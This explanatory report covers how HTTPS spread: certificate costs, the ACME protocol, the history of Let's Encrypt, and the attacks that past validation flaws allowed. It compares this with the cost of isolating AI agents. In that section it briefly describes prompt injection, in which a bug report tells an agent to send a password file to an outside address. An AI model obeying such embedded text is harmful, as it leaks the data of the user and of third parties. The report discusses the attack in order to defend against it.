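# How HTTPS became the web's default, and which of its methods could work for isolating AI agents

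## What HTTPS protects, what it used to cost, and why it is compared with isolating AI agents

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange pages. Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced it in the mid-1990s to protect card payments and passwords, but most of the web did not use it for about twenty years. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports, from Google Chrome's usage data, that the share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose from 30 to 45 per cent in 2015 to 72 to 95 per cent by 2019. HTTPS spread mostly because using it came to require less money, labour and waiting time.

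AI agents, which are language models that run commands, browse the web and send messages on a person's behalf, now raise a similar difficulty. People can confine them, but doing so takes effort and makes the agents slower and less useful. Whether the web's methods could remove these drawbacks too depends on what kind of drawbacks HTTPS had, so this report covers the web first.

### What HTTPS protects

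A request for a plain HTTP page passes through a series of machines, such as a café's Wi-Fi router, the internet provider's equipment, and equipment on the networks in between. The request and the page travel as readable text, so whoever runs one of these machines can see which page a visitor asked for, what they typed into a form, and the cookie that keeps them logged in. They can also change the page before passing it on. Citizen Lab's *Bad Traffic* (2018), from a research group at the University of Toronto, describes devices inside Telecom Egypt's network that apparently hijacked unencrypted connections en masse, sending people who had requested ordinary pages to advertising links and to scripts that mined cryptocurrency in their browsers.

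HTTPS carries HTTP messages inside TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection and authenticates the server. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections: machines along the way cannot read the traffic, they cannot alter it, and the browser knows it has reached the intended server. The first two depend on the third, because an impostor at the other end of the encrypted connection could decrypt the traffic and then read or alter it.

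That assurance comes from a certificate, a signed file that binds a domain name to a server's public key. The server keeps the matching private key secret. When a browser connects, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks that the name matches the site it asked for, that the certificate is within its validity dates, and that the signature is valid. The browser and server then agree on a secret key for the session, which an impostor could not do without the private key, and encrypt everything that follows.

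The signature comes from a certificate authority, or CA, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a domain. Browser and operating system makers each run a root program, which is a list of the CAs they accept and the rules those CAs must follow. A CA on the list usually signs through an intermediate certificate, so a server has to send a short chain of certificates that leads back to the list. A well-known weakness of this system is that nearly every CA can sign for any domain. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem*, counted 683 organisations with that power. Turktrust, a small Turkish CA, accidentally gave a customer a certificate that could sign others, and somebody used it to sign one for Google's domains.

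CAs vary in how much they check before signing a certificate. For domain validation, a CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. For more expensive certificates, it also checks the company behind the domain, but the encryption is the same, and Aas and colleagues cite research in which visitors neither noticed nor understood the difference. A fraudster who registers a lookalike domain controls it and can get a valid certificate for it, so the certificate is not evidence that the site is honest. When Felt and colleagues made their measurements, an eavesdropper could also still see the server's name and the length of the messages sent over HTTPS. Nor does encryption protect against flaws in the website itself.

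### What it cost a site owner in 2015

In mid-2015, the five largest CAs that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year for one covering a single domain, with prices ranging from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec. A wildcard certificate, which covers all of a domain's immediate subdomains, averaged $766. Browsers treated all domain-validated certificates alike, so paying more for one didn't protect visitors any better.

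These figures come from Aas and colleagues, several of whom founded Let's Encrypt, the free CA that opened to the public that December. Using a plain average of list prices makes their case look slightly stronger than it is. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) gives $80 as an example of what a CA might charge. Another CA, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged for cancelling one. That became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug exposed servers' private keys and many sites had to cancel their certificates at once. A $178 certificate was a minor expense for a shop that took card payments, but for a personal site on hosting at, say, $5 a month, it was about three times the yearly hosting bill.

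Setting up HTTPS also took work. The server's operator used a command-line tool to generate a private key and, from it, a certificate signing request, which contains the public key and the domain name. They sent the request to a CA, proved that they controlled the domain, paid, and waited, sometimes for days. When the certificate arrived, they configured the server to load it along with the certificate chain, and chose which TLS versions and encryption algorithms to allow. They had to repeat much of this about a year later.

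For *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing* (2017), Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues watched capable people attempt the middle part of this. In December 2015 they brought 28 university students into a lab for two hours each. All had taken security courses and scored well on a quiz based partly on job advertisements for system administrators, and 17 had set up TLS before. Each student played the administrator of a small company facing a security audit. They had to set up HTTPS on Apache, the most common web server at the time, and think aloud while an experimenter took notes.

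Four of the 28 never got it working, and all four were among the 11 who had not configured TLS before. Of the 24 who succeeded, six earned some form of A under the criteria of a widely used test from the security company Qualys. Two-thirds got a B, mostly because their servers did not send the full certificate chain.

One of the four participants who failed said, "I have absolutely no idea what I'm doing." Early in the process, 19 participants had to make their signing request more than once, and 14 incorrectly filled in the "common name" field, where the domain name belongs. Six created a self-signed certificate, which no CA has signed, and tried to upload it to the CA instead of a request. All but six found Apache's configuration files confusing. Two people protected their private keys with passphrases, "abc123" and "pass". Participants visited 60 websites on average, and one visited 147.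 They switched between tutorials that contradicted each other, and when they had to choose encryption algorithms, they copied what the search results recommended.

The trial involved only 28 students, working in a lab rather than as administrators on the job. But the seven security auditors whom Krombholz and colleagues interviewed the next spring described similarly weak configurations at real companies. The trial was also easier than a real deployment, because the researchers supplied a mock CA with a simple web form, so the students didn't have to compare prices, pay, prove control of a domain, or renew a certificate. The four failures and the two hours are more relevant than the B grades to why so many sites had no HTTPS at all, since a B-grade server does encrypt its traffic.

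Certificates also had to be renewed, a step the lab left out, and many were not replaced before they expired. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the public internet 110 times between June 2012 and August 2013 and recorded when each certificate disappeared from the servers. About 20 per cent of expiring certificates from trusted CAs were still in place after their expiry date. In a scan from March 2013, some 595,000 servers, 5.8 per cent of those with certificates from trusted CAs, were presenting an expired one. Aas and colleagues later described the 20 per cent as lapsed renewals, which is slightly loose because an outside scan cannot show whether an owner forgot to renew or had abandoned the machine. In either case, visitors saw a browser warning. Missing one renewal date could therefore scare people away from a site that otherwise worked, a risk that plain HTTP did not have.

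Owners also feared that encryption would slow their pages, and in 2014 it often did. For *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS*, Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014) loaded each of the 500 most popular websites 20 times over HTTP and then over HTTPS. On a 3G mobile connection, HTTPS added more than half a second for about 90 per cent of the sites, and at least 1.2 seconds for a quarter of them. On fibre, it added more than half a second for 40 per cent. Much of the delay came from the handshake described above, which needed two round trips across the network before any of the page could follow. The researchers emptied the browser's cache before each load, so the figures describe first visits. The encryption itself took little computing power. Naylor and colleagues quote Gmail's engineers, who put it at under 1 per cent of processor load on their front-end machines.

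Google's servers were not typical, however. Bowman (2014), who ran websites for a living, complained on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list that HTTPS would raise his hosting costs and prevent shared caches from serving his pages. These caches are machines along the network that keep copies of popular pages and deliver them to nearby users. He could not see how a small business would justify the expense.

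### Who paid and who benefited

Site owners bore nearly all of these costs, while much of the protection went to visitors. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes the problem in general terms. Let *cᵢ* be person *i*'s cost of adopting a security technology, and *bᵢ(A)* the benefit to that person once everyone in the group *A* has adopted it. Adoption is good for the group as a whole when the sum of *bᵢ(A) − cᵢ* over all its members is positive. That sum can be positive even when *bᵢ(A)* is smaller than *cᵢ* for some members, and members who expect to lose will not adopt unless somebody pays them, forces them or lowers their cost.

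Suppose a blog has 10,000 readers who would each value a private and unaltered connection at five cents a year, and that switching to HTTPS would cost the blogger $250 for a certificate and an afternoon's work. The readers would pay nothing, because their browsers already support HTTPS, and together they would gain $500 in the first year, twice the blogger's cost. The blogger would gain almost nothing, so the blog stays on HTTP. Collecting the money from the readers is impractical because each one's share is so small.

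Visitors did not press for HTTPS either. Browsers tried plain HTTP first unless an address began with "https", and Ozment and Schechter note that most people could not reliably tell whether a page was secure. The auditors told Krombholz and colleagues that companies did not see themselves as targets for this kind of interception.

Shops and banks were the exception, partly because Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS. The requirement worked for those merchants but did not lead other sites to adopt HTTPS. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 server certificates in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. Adoption was hardest to increase in shared hosting, where one machine serves many small sites. Shared hosting has the lowest prices and profit margins, and Aertsen and colleagues call it the part of the market where one would least expect encryption.

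More sites eventually adopted HTTPS because software began to obtain and renew certificates automatically, hosting companies switched HTTPS on for their customers, the handshake became faster, and browser makers put pressure on the sites that held out.

### AI agents and the cost of isolating them

An AI agent works in a loop. A program gives a language model a task and a set of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a page to open. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might read the project's files, download a library, edit some code and run the tests. Unless someone has restricted it, the agent has all the access of the person who started it, which may include saved passwords and customers' records.

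The agent can do damage by mistake, for instance by deleting the wrong folder. It can also be misled by prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction and follows it. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and does not always distinguish between them. For example, a bug report might include an instruction to send the contents of a password file to an outside address, and an agent with access to the file and a network connection could comply.

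Isolation means limiting what an agent can read, change or contact, whatever it tries to do. The usual tool is a sandbox, an enforced boundary around a running program's files, processes and network access. If the sandbox contains only the project folder and permits connections only to an allowlist of approved addresses, the agent in the example cannot read the password file or connect to the attacker. With a permission prompt, by contrast, the program stops and asks a person to approve the agent's next action, so the protection depends on how much attention that person pays.

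Both have drawbacks. A sandbox without a network connection stops the agent from downloading libraries it needs. Somebody has to write the allowlist and keep it up to date. Prompts interrupt the user, who saves little effort by delegating a job if they must approve every command. As on the web, the burden and the benefit seem to fall on different people, though less unevenly. The agent's user bears the inconvenience, but some of the files at risk belong to customers and colleagues who have no say in how the agent runs, while others are the user's own.

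Isolation also differs from HTTPS in how it protects, and this is where the comparison is weakest. Isolation takes abilities away from the agent, which may need some of them to do its work. A page sent over HTTPS is the same page, so nearly all the burdens of HTTPS were incidental to its protection, and engineers could reduce them towards zero without weakening it. Automation, platform defaults, faster technology and outside pressure might make isolation as small a burden as HTTPS became. That depends on how much of the burden is setup and waiting, which software can take over, and how much comes from the agent being able to do less.

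## ACME: how a certificate is issued without a person

ACME, the Automatic Certificate Management Environment, automates the exchange with a CA that server operators used to handle by hand. A client program, usually running on the web server, communicates with a program at the CA. The founders of Let's Encrypt designed a first version for its launch in 2015. Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues set out the second version in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (2019), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted as a standard. They estimated from informal tests that webmasters often needed one to three hours to obtain and install a certificate by hand.

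### One certificate, step by step

Suppose a baker has registered bakery.example and pointed it at a rented server. She starts an ACME client, types in the domain name and agrees to the CA's terms, and the client then obtains the certificate without further input from her.

The client first opens an account with the CA. It generates an account key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the CA. The account has no password, and an email address is optional. The CA stores the public key and replies with a web address that identifies the account.

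From then on, the client signs its requests with the private key. Each signature also covers a nonce, a random value that the CA has issued and will accept only once, so someone who copies a signed request cannot send it again. The signature covers the address the request is meant for as well. A CA may put another company's relay in front of its machines to absorb attacks, and without the signed address, that company could divert a request to a different function.

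The client next sends an order listing the names the certificate should cover, here just bakery.example. The CA replies with a deadline and an authorization, which is its record of whether this account has proved control of this name. The authorization starts as "pending" and lists the challenges the CA will accept as proof, along with a token, a random string of at least 128 bits that nobody could guess.

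Say the client chooses the HTTP challenge, which requires it to publish a small file on the website. The file contains the key authorization, a value that the client builds from the token and the account key:

> key authorization = token + "." + base64url(SHA-256(account public key))

SHA-256 is a hash function. It turns any input into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same one. Base64url is a way of writing the fingerprint in letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, which takes 43 characters. If the token were "q7Lw…Zk" and the fingerprint "4fTn…9c", the client would publish the second line below at the address in the first:

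```
http://bakery.example/.well-known/acme-challenge/q7Lw…Zk
q7Lw…Zk.4fTn…9c
```

The client then tells the CA that the file is ready. The CA looks up bakery.example in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates names into network addresses. It connects to the server on port 80, the usual port for plain HTTP, fetches the file and compares its contents with the value it has computed itself. If they match, the CA marks the authorization "valid". If the file has not appeared yet, the CA can try again a few seconds later.

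The client now sends a certificate signing request, using a second key pair that belongs to the website rather than the account. The CA rejects the request if the names in it differ from those in the order, or if the client has reused the account key. Otherwise the CA signs the certificate and the client downloads it. By default the download includes the intermediate certificates, so the baker does not have to assemble the certificate chain, which many students in Krombholz and colleagues' trial left incomplete.

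ACME does not cover the server's own settings, which had also confused the students, but some ACME clients do. Certbot, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, edits the configuration files of Apache and other web servers, runs checks, and undoes its changes if a check fails. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee the intended result, partly because the configuration languages lack precise specifications.

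The client renews a certificate by placing a new order. Cancelling a certificate takes one signed request, and the certificate's own private key is enough to sign it. Anyone who finds a leaked key can therefore have the certificate cancelled without finding its owner.

### Why the file contains the account key's fingerprint

A file containing only the token would show that someone who controlled the website had responded to the CA, but not which account that person was using. Suppose an attacker runs the relay in front of the CA and has opened his own account. When the bakery's order arrives, he holds it back and sends an identical order signed with his own key. The CA issues a token for the attacker's order, which he passes to the bakery's client, and the client publishes it as usual. The CA finds the token on the bakery's website and authorizes the attacker.

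This attack fails when the file includes the fingerprint, because the bakery's client publishes the fingerprint of the bakery's key, while the CA expects the fingerprint of the attacker's key. For the same reason, the file doesn't need to be secret. Anyone can read or copy it, but only the bakery's account can use it.

Bhargavan and colleagues analyzed ACME mathematically while the IETF was still working on it. According to Aas and colleagues, Bhargavan's team described the protocol in the applied pi calculus, a formal language for programs that exchange messages, and showed that it was secure against stronger attackers than a traditional CA's procedures could withstand. The team also found subtle weaknesses in ACME's authentication, and the second version includes changes they recommended. IETF reviewers found a privacy problem. In the first version, a client could fetch records from the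 CA without signing the request, so the CA could not check whether the client was entitled to see them. The second version requires a signature for these requests.

### HTTP, DNS and TLS-ALPN challenges

ACME offers several challenges because servers differ in what their operators can change automatically. Aas and colleagues counted 266 million successful challenges at Let's Encrypt in the 90 days before 22 September 2019, divided as follows:

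| Challenge | What the client does | Typical setup | Wildcards | Share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Publishes a file on port 80 | One public web server | No | 86% |
| DNS | Adds a text record to the domain's DNS entries | Servers closed to the public | Yes | 13% |
| TLS-ALPN | Presents a special certificate on port 443 | Large hosting companies | No | 0.3% |

Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, a guide last updated in February 2026, still lists the HTTP challenge as the most common, though without percentages.

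Passing the HTTP challenge proves that the applicant can publish files on the server to which the domain points. It is probably used so much more than the other challenges because an ordinary website already has everything it needs. It is more awkward when several servers share a site's traffic, because the CA's request could reach any of them and each must have the file. The servers can instead redirect the request to a single machine that manages all the certificates. Let's Encrypt follows up to ten redirects in a row.

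For the DNS challenge, the client hashes the key authorization and places the result in a text record at _acme-challenge.bakery.example. This proves that the applicant can edit the domain's DNS entries. The CA never contacts the web server, so the method also works for machines inside a company's private network. But the DNS provider has to let software edit the entries, and a change can take up to an hour to reach all the provider's machines. The client also needs a credential to make the change. Let's Encrypt warns that keeping full DNS credentials on a web server makes a break-in much more serious, and recommends using credentials with narrower powers or running the check from a separate machine.

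Let's Encrypt accepts only DNS proof for wildcard certificates. A certificate for *.bakery.example is valid for shop.bakery.example and every other name at that level, including names that do not exist yet. Publishing a file on one web server does not show control of the other names. But someone who can edit the domain's DNS entries could create any of those names, point it at their own server and get a certificate for it. A wildcard certificate therefore gives them little they could not already get one name at a time.

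The TLS-ALPN challenge takes place inside the TLS handshake. ALPN is a field in which the connecting program names the protocol it wants to use once the connection is encrypted. The CA names a protocol reserved for ACME, and the server must respond with a self-signed certificate containing a value from the CA. This suits hosting companies with relays that decrypt traffic for many sites, because the relay can pass the check without handling any web pages. It can also suit software that is not mainly a web server, such as the Stalwart mail server, which uses it by default according to Stalwart's *Challenge types*.

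Newer challenge types are mostly meant to make DNS validation easier. Google Trust Services and Certainly, a CA owned by the network company Fastly, began offering one called dns-account-01 in 2026. It gives each account a separate record name, so several companies serving the same domain can each get certificates without overwriting one another's records.

*Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation*, a draft written for the IETF by Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, proposes a more radical method called DNS-PERSIST-01. The domain's owner creates one lasting DNS record naming a CA and an account at that CA. The CA reads this record whenever the account requests a certificate, and nobody has to change it. The owner can extend the permission to wildcards or give it an end date.

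Frank (2026), writing for Let's Encrypt in *DNS-PERSIST-01*, explains that the owner can keep DNS credentials off the machines that request certificates, but that the account key becomes much more valuable, because whoever holds it can obtain certificates for as long as the DNS record stays in place. Barnes and colleagues already considered theft of an account key worse than theft of a website's key. A thief with the account key can obtain and cancel certificates, and can replace the key to lock the owner out.

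The CA/Browser Forum, the consortium of CAs and browser makers that writes the industry's rules, approved the method unanimously in October 2025, and Let's Encrypt aimed to offer it by the middle of 2026. It was still unavailable in October 2026, according to *What's taking DNS-PERSIST-01 so long?* (Gardner, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells certificate management. Gardner attributed the delay to a failed Forum ballot and a rewrite for security reasons, among other things.

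### Security without a manual override

Automation made each certificate so cheap to issue that Let's Encrypt, which is funded by sponsorship, can give them away. It also removed some of the ways in which CAs had issued certificates to the wrong people. Let's Encrypt's software issues certificates only through the sequence of requests described above. Employees cannot use it to create a certificate by hand or make an exception to the rules, so an impostor who phones with a plausible story about a lost password cannot persuade them to issue one.

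A single route for issuing certificates is also easier to inspect. The code is public, and its developers kept it as small as they could so that auditors could verify it. A separate program checks every certificate against the industry's technical rules, and even a minor notice stops the CA from issuing it. By 2019 Let's Encrypt was issuing more than a million certificates on its busiest days, far too many for its 13 employees to examine.

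People still write the software and run the machines. Aas and colleagues concede that a rogue engineer might get a false certificate issued, although the CA would probably find out afterwards. Barnes and colleagues list several checks that ACME leaves out, such as whether a name belongs to a known phishing site, or whether the domain's owner has published a record forbidding the CA to issue for it. An automated CA makes these checks only if somebody has programmed them.

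Automation also increases the scale of mistakes. An employee who misreads an application gives one certificate to the wrong person, but software that applies a badly designed test can give one to anyone who has worked out how to pass it. ACME's designers twice designed such a test, and both times the problem arose in shared hosting.

### Challenges that failed on shared servers

Sites on a shared server have the same network address, and the server uses the name in each request to choose between them. An early design of the HTTP challenge allowed the CA to fetch the file over either HTTP or HTTPS. In 2015 Kasten and Eckersley, two of the founders of Let's Encrypt, noticed that when Apache received an HTTPS request for a site that had not enabled HTTPS, it responded with the first HTTPS site in its configuration file, whoever owned it. If the bakery's site had no HTTPS and a stranger's HTTPS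 site came first in the configuration, the stranger could put the bakery's challenge file on his own site and receive a certificate for bakery.example. The designers therefore restricted the challenge to plain HTTP.

The other flawed test, the TLS-SNI challenge, was in public use until early 2018. SNI is the field at the start of a TLS handshake where a browser names the site it is connecting to. In the challenge, the CA connected to the domain's network address but requested a random name ending in ".acme.invalid". The applicant passed if the server presented a certificate containing that name.

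This assumed that hosting companies would not let customers upload certificates for names they did not own. Franz Rosén, a security researcher, showed that many did. An attacker could rent space on the server that hosted bakery.example and ask Let's Encrypt for a certificate for the bakery's domain. Let's Encrypt would give him an invented name, and he would make a certificate for that name and upload it to his hosting account. When Let's Encrypt connected to the bakery's address and asked for the invented name, the shared server would present the attacker's certificate, and he would pass the check without changing anything on the bakery's site.

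Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge at once, then allowed it again for a small number of hosting companies that did not have the flaw, and removed it in March 2019. Its replacement is TLS-ALPN, in which the CA asks for the real domain name and only a server whose software supports the special ACME protocol will respond. A proof about ACME's messages, like the one from Bhargavan and colleagues, could hardly have prevented the flaw, which came from a wrong assumption about how hosting companies set up their servers.

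Similar gaps remain, and the site's owner has to close them. If a server lets ordinary users write to the folder for challenge files, any of them can get a certificate for the whole site. If a site redirects every unknown address to another domain, that domain's owner can pass the HTTP challenge. But the company that hosts a website can always pass, because its server is the one visitors reach, and Barnes and colleagues say that nothing can be done about this.

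### Hijacked routes and checks from several places

An attacker can also divert the CA's request without tampering with the website. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and they often accept these announcements without proof. An attacker who controls a network can announce that the bakery's address is on it. If the CA's internet provider accepts the announcement, the CA's request for the challenge file goes to the attacker, who returns a file with the fingerprint of his own account key. The fingerprint doesn't prevent this, because the attacker placed the order and the CA expects his key.

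Such attacks are rare, but in August 2022 somebody hijacked the addresses of a cryptocurrency service, Celer Bridge, and used them to obtain a valid certificate from a CA other than Let's Encrypt. *Multi-Perspective Validation & Geoblocking FAQ*, a guide that members of the Let's Encrypt forum maintain, cites the case as a reason for checking each domain from several places.

This defence works because false routes often spread through only part of the internet. A network near the attacker may accept a false route while a network on another continent still uses the true one. The goals in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, included making the vantage points diverse enough to resist an attack and keeping the delay from the extra requests small.

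When Let's Encrypt (2020) announced the original arrangement in February 2020, the CA made one request from its main data centre and three from elsewhere. An attacker had to divert the main request and at least two of the other three at the same time to get a false certificate. Let's Encrypt increased the total to five requests in March 2024, and in October 2026 it announced two more remote locations, bringing the total to seven. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) gives 10 November as the planned date for full use. The main request and a set minimum of the others must succeed, so one broken connection need not block a certificate.

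A rule that the CA/Browser Forum (2024) adopted in August 2024 now requires other CAs to check from several places too. According to a timetable published by SwissSign, a Swiss CA, the minimum was two remote locations from September 2025, rising in stages to five in December 2026. The rule counts locations as separate only if they are at least 500 kilometres apart (*Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*).

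Checking from more locations makes an attack harder, but an attacker whose false route reaches all of them can still succeed. The checks also inconvenience businesses that block foreign traffic, because they must let the CA's requests through from several countries. Let's Encrypt changes the locations from time to time, so a fixed list of permitted countries will eventually fail. The forum's guide suggests opening only the path for challenge files, or opening the firewall for the five to ten seconds the check takes. Owners who want to keep the web server closed can use the DNS challenge.

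### A condition that a program can check

ACME depends on the CA having to verify only that the applicant controls the domain. In the web's early years, CAs did not test this directly. Unmitigated Risk's *Domain Control Validation Grew Up. It Only Took Thirty Years* describes their practice as closer to institutional faith than to proof, with CAs in effect guessing from who answered the phone. In an ACME challenge, the CA gives the applicant a task that requires control of the domain, then checks whether the applicant has done it.

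Control of a domain is thus machine-checkable, meaning that a program can decide whether an applicant has it without anyone's judgement. The CA can test it from outside, without access to the applicant's machines or trust in what the applicant says. The token is new each time, so an old response can't be reused. The check takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so the CA can repeat it for every certificate. When the IETF published the standard, it advertised that ACME could set up a secure website "in just a few seconds".

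Many other things a visitor might want to know about a website can't be tested this way. Somebody has to examine documents to confirm that a registered company runs bakery.example, which is one reason Let's Encrypt doesn't offer certificates that confirm a company's identity. No file on the server could show that the baker is honest. The designers also had to find a test for control of a domain that measured the right thing. TLS-SNI was as fast and automatic as its replacement, but on many shared servers it only showed that the applicant could upload a certificate to the same machine as the website.

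## Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies: who took over the cost

ACME automated most of the work of getting a certificate, but someone still had to run a CA, pay for it, and get browsers to trust it. A small nonprofit did this for most of the web's sites. Hosting companies did much of the remaining work, which was installing the software and turning on HTTPS, and many of their customers didn't have to do anything.

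### Two projects become one nonprofit

In 2012 Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) led a group designing a protocol for issuing and renewing certificates automatically. Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla were leading separate work on a free, automated CA at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The groups heard about each other and joined forces in May 2013, founding the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) to run what became Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues explain that they chose a nonprofit because they thought having no owners or profit motive would keep it serving the public over the long term. ISRG had no full-time employee until April 2015. Engineers at Mozilla, EFF, Cisco and other organisations built the first version of Let's Encrypt while still employed there.

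Getting browsers and devices to trust a new CA was harder than getting the software to run it. A new CA can apply to the root programs, but an accepted root reaches people only when they update their browser or operating system. After Google added a root to its list, years could pass before most Android phones had it. Until then, visitors with older devices would have seen a warning on every site that used the new CA, and few site owners would have tolerated that, even for a free certificate.

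ISRG therefore first tried to buy a root that devices already trusted. It estimated the price at $1 million to $8 million, depending on how many devices trusted the root, how long it had until it expired, which algorithm it used and what liabilities came with it. Even the lowest estimate was more than ISRG's total spending in 2015, which was $976,372 according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*. ISRG made a few offers but never completed a purchase.

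In October 2014 Let's Encrypt reached an agreement with IdenTrust, an established certificate authority whose root certificate Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust would cross-sign the intermediate certificate that Let's Encrypt used to sign websites' certificates, which meant signing it with IdenTrust's own root. Browsers could then follow the chain from a website's certificate through the intermediate to IdenTrust's root, so the certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start without updates.

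In ISRG's *10 years* (2025), Aas wrote that Let's Encrypt could not have launched its service without IdenTrust, which had no precedent for such an arrangement and little reason to consider it. All the major root programs had accepted ISRG's own root by August 2018, but in 2019 ISRG still planned to rely on IdenTrust's by default until July 2020. Old devices remain a problem for new CAs. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, is preparing its own free CA, and ADSLZone's *Cloudflare quiere darte certificados HTTPS gratis* (2026) reports that Cloudflare will use a root from another CA, GlobalSign, to reach older devices.

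### Why DANE did not spread

DANE (DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities), which dates from 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened, would have made certificates free by a different route. The bakery would put a fingerprint of its server's key in its own DNS entries. The browser would look up the fingerprint and compare it with the key the server presented. DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS, would show that nobody had altered the entry on the way, so the bakery would not need a CA.

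Aas and colleagues report that by 2019 essentially no web servers used DANE and no major browser supported it. A site owner who set it up gained nothing while browsers ignored it, and still needed an ordinary certificate. A browser maker who added support would have found almost no sites to use it with. Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates, which browsers had accepted since the 1990s, so the first site to use it got the full benefit immediately.

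This deadlock may not fully explain why DANE failed to spread, because DANE had other defects, as Aas and colleagues acknowledge. But other proposals that needed new browser software also failed to spread, including Sovereign Keys, which Eckersley proposed in 2011, before he helped found Let's Encrypt.

### About a cent per certificate

Each certificate Let's Encrypt issued in 2018 cost roughly one cent. ISRG spent $3,018,616 that year, when Let's Encrypt was its only project. Let's Encrypt issued its 100 millionth certificate on 28 June 2017, according to a timeline from ISRG (2023), and had issued 538 million by 21 January 2019. That is 438 million in 572 days, or about 280 million a year, at about 1.1 cents each. Issuance was rising, so the 2018 cost was probably slightly lower.

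The same calculation for 2024 has to use only Let's Encrypt's share of ISRG's spending, because ISRG had taken on two other projects by then. According to ISRG (2024), Let's Encrypt accounted for 48 per cent of spending and issued nearly 5 million certificates a day. ISRG (2025) gives shares of spending but no total in dollars, so 2024 is the latest year for which the calculation is possible.

| | 2018 | 2024 |
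|---|---|---|
| ISRG's total spending | $3.02 million | $7.93 million |
| Spent on Let's Encrypt | $3.02 million | about $3.8 million |
| Certificates issued | about 280 million | about 1.8 billion |
| Cost per certificate | about 1.1 cents | about 0.2 cents |

These figures are somewhat too low because they leave out donated services and hosting, and the 48 per cent excludes administration and fundraising. Adding Let's Encrypt's share of administration and fundraising would bring the cost of a certificate in 2024 to about a quarter of a cent. A site that renews every 60 days needs about six certificates a year, so serving it cost roughly six cents in 2018 and one or two cents in 2024. The average commercial price in 2015 was $178 a year, though that also had to cover sales, customer support and profit.

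The cost per certificate fell because most of Let's Encrypt's spending does not depend on how many certificates it issues. Staff accounted for about two-thirds of the budget in 2018, and they mostly wrote software and maintained machines. Between 2018 and 2024, certificate output rose more than sixfold while spending on Let's Encrypt rose by about a quarter.

Technology companies paid for most of this at first. Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust were the first sponsors, and corporate sponsorship made up 83 per cent of ISRG's funding in 2018. Some sponsors had a direct use for free certificates. A Cisco engineer explains in ISRG's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) that the company builds them into several of its products. By 2025 sponsorship had fallen to 40 per cent of funding, and grants and donations made up nearly half. The Ford Foundation is giving $1 million over three years. Newsroom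 America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is investing more than €1 million in certificates that can withstand quantum computers.

A few sponsors valued an encrypted web enough to pay for everyone, so nobody had to collect small sums from readers like the blogger's. The sponsors' total bill was also far smaller than the blogger's $250 multiplied by the number of sites on the web.

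### Why free certificates and automation needed each other

StartCom had given away some certificates, and other CAs had automated part of the work, but no CA had combined free certificates with automation. Aas and colleagues argue that each depends on the other.

A free CA needs automation because it can't afford to pay people to examine applications. Spending five minutes on each certificate issued in 2018 would have taken employees about 23 million hours, a year's work for some 12,000 people.

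Automation needs free certificates because software that renews a paid certificate has to charge somebody's card, and cards expire. The renewal then fails and visitors see a warning, which automation should prevent. With a free certificate, the owner can set up the renewal software once and forget about it.

Payment is a bigger obstacle for hosting companies, which would have to buy certificates for customers who had not asked for them. In 2019 the website builder Squarespace hosted 4.9 million names with Let's Encrypt certificates. At $69 each, the lowest price among the big commercial CAs in 2015, those certificates would have cost $338 million a year. Squarespace would surely have negotiated a discount, but even at a dollar each the bill would have exceeded ISRG's budget.

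For organisations that already paid for certificates, the saving was often in labour. The Bavarian government's IT centre had been renewing 1,500 certificates a year. An administrator there told ISRG that the work became negligible after the switch to Let's Encrypt.

### HTTPS for customers who did nothing

Certbot, EFF's client, made HTTPS much easier for people who ran their own servers, but they still had to decide to install Certbot. Most owners of small sites rent space from a hosting company, which controls the server's configuration. Before Let's Encrypt, many of these companies offered no way to enable HTTPS, or expected customers to buy a certificate elsewhere and upload it.

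Once a customer points a domain at a hosting company's servers, the company's software can obtain, install and renew the certificate without the customer's help. The company can pass the CA's check itself because it runs the server.

WordPress.com extended HTTPS to all its sites in April 2016. Squarespace and the website builder Wix did the same for their customers. Many smaller hosting companies got automatic HTTPS through a plugin for cPanel, the control panel their customers use to manage their sites. The plugin requests certificates from Let's Encrypt. By 2019 about 200 hosting providers had built Let's Encrypt into their services.

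Requests to Let's Encrypt in December 2018 and January 2019 show how differently these routes worked:

| Client | Share of client addresses | Share of certificates | Share of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certbot | 49.5% | 16.4% | 11.3% |
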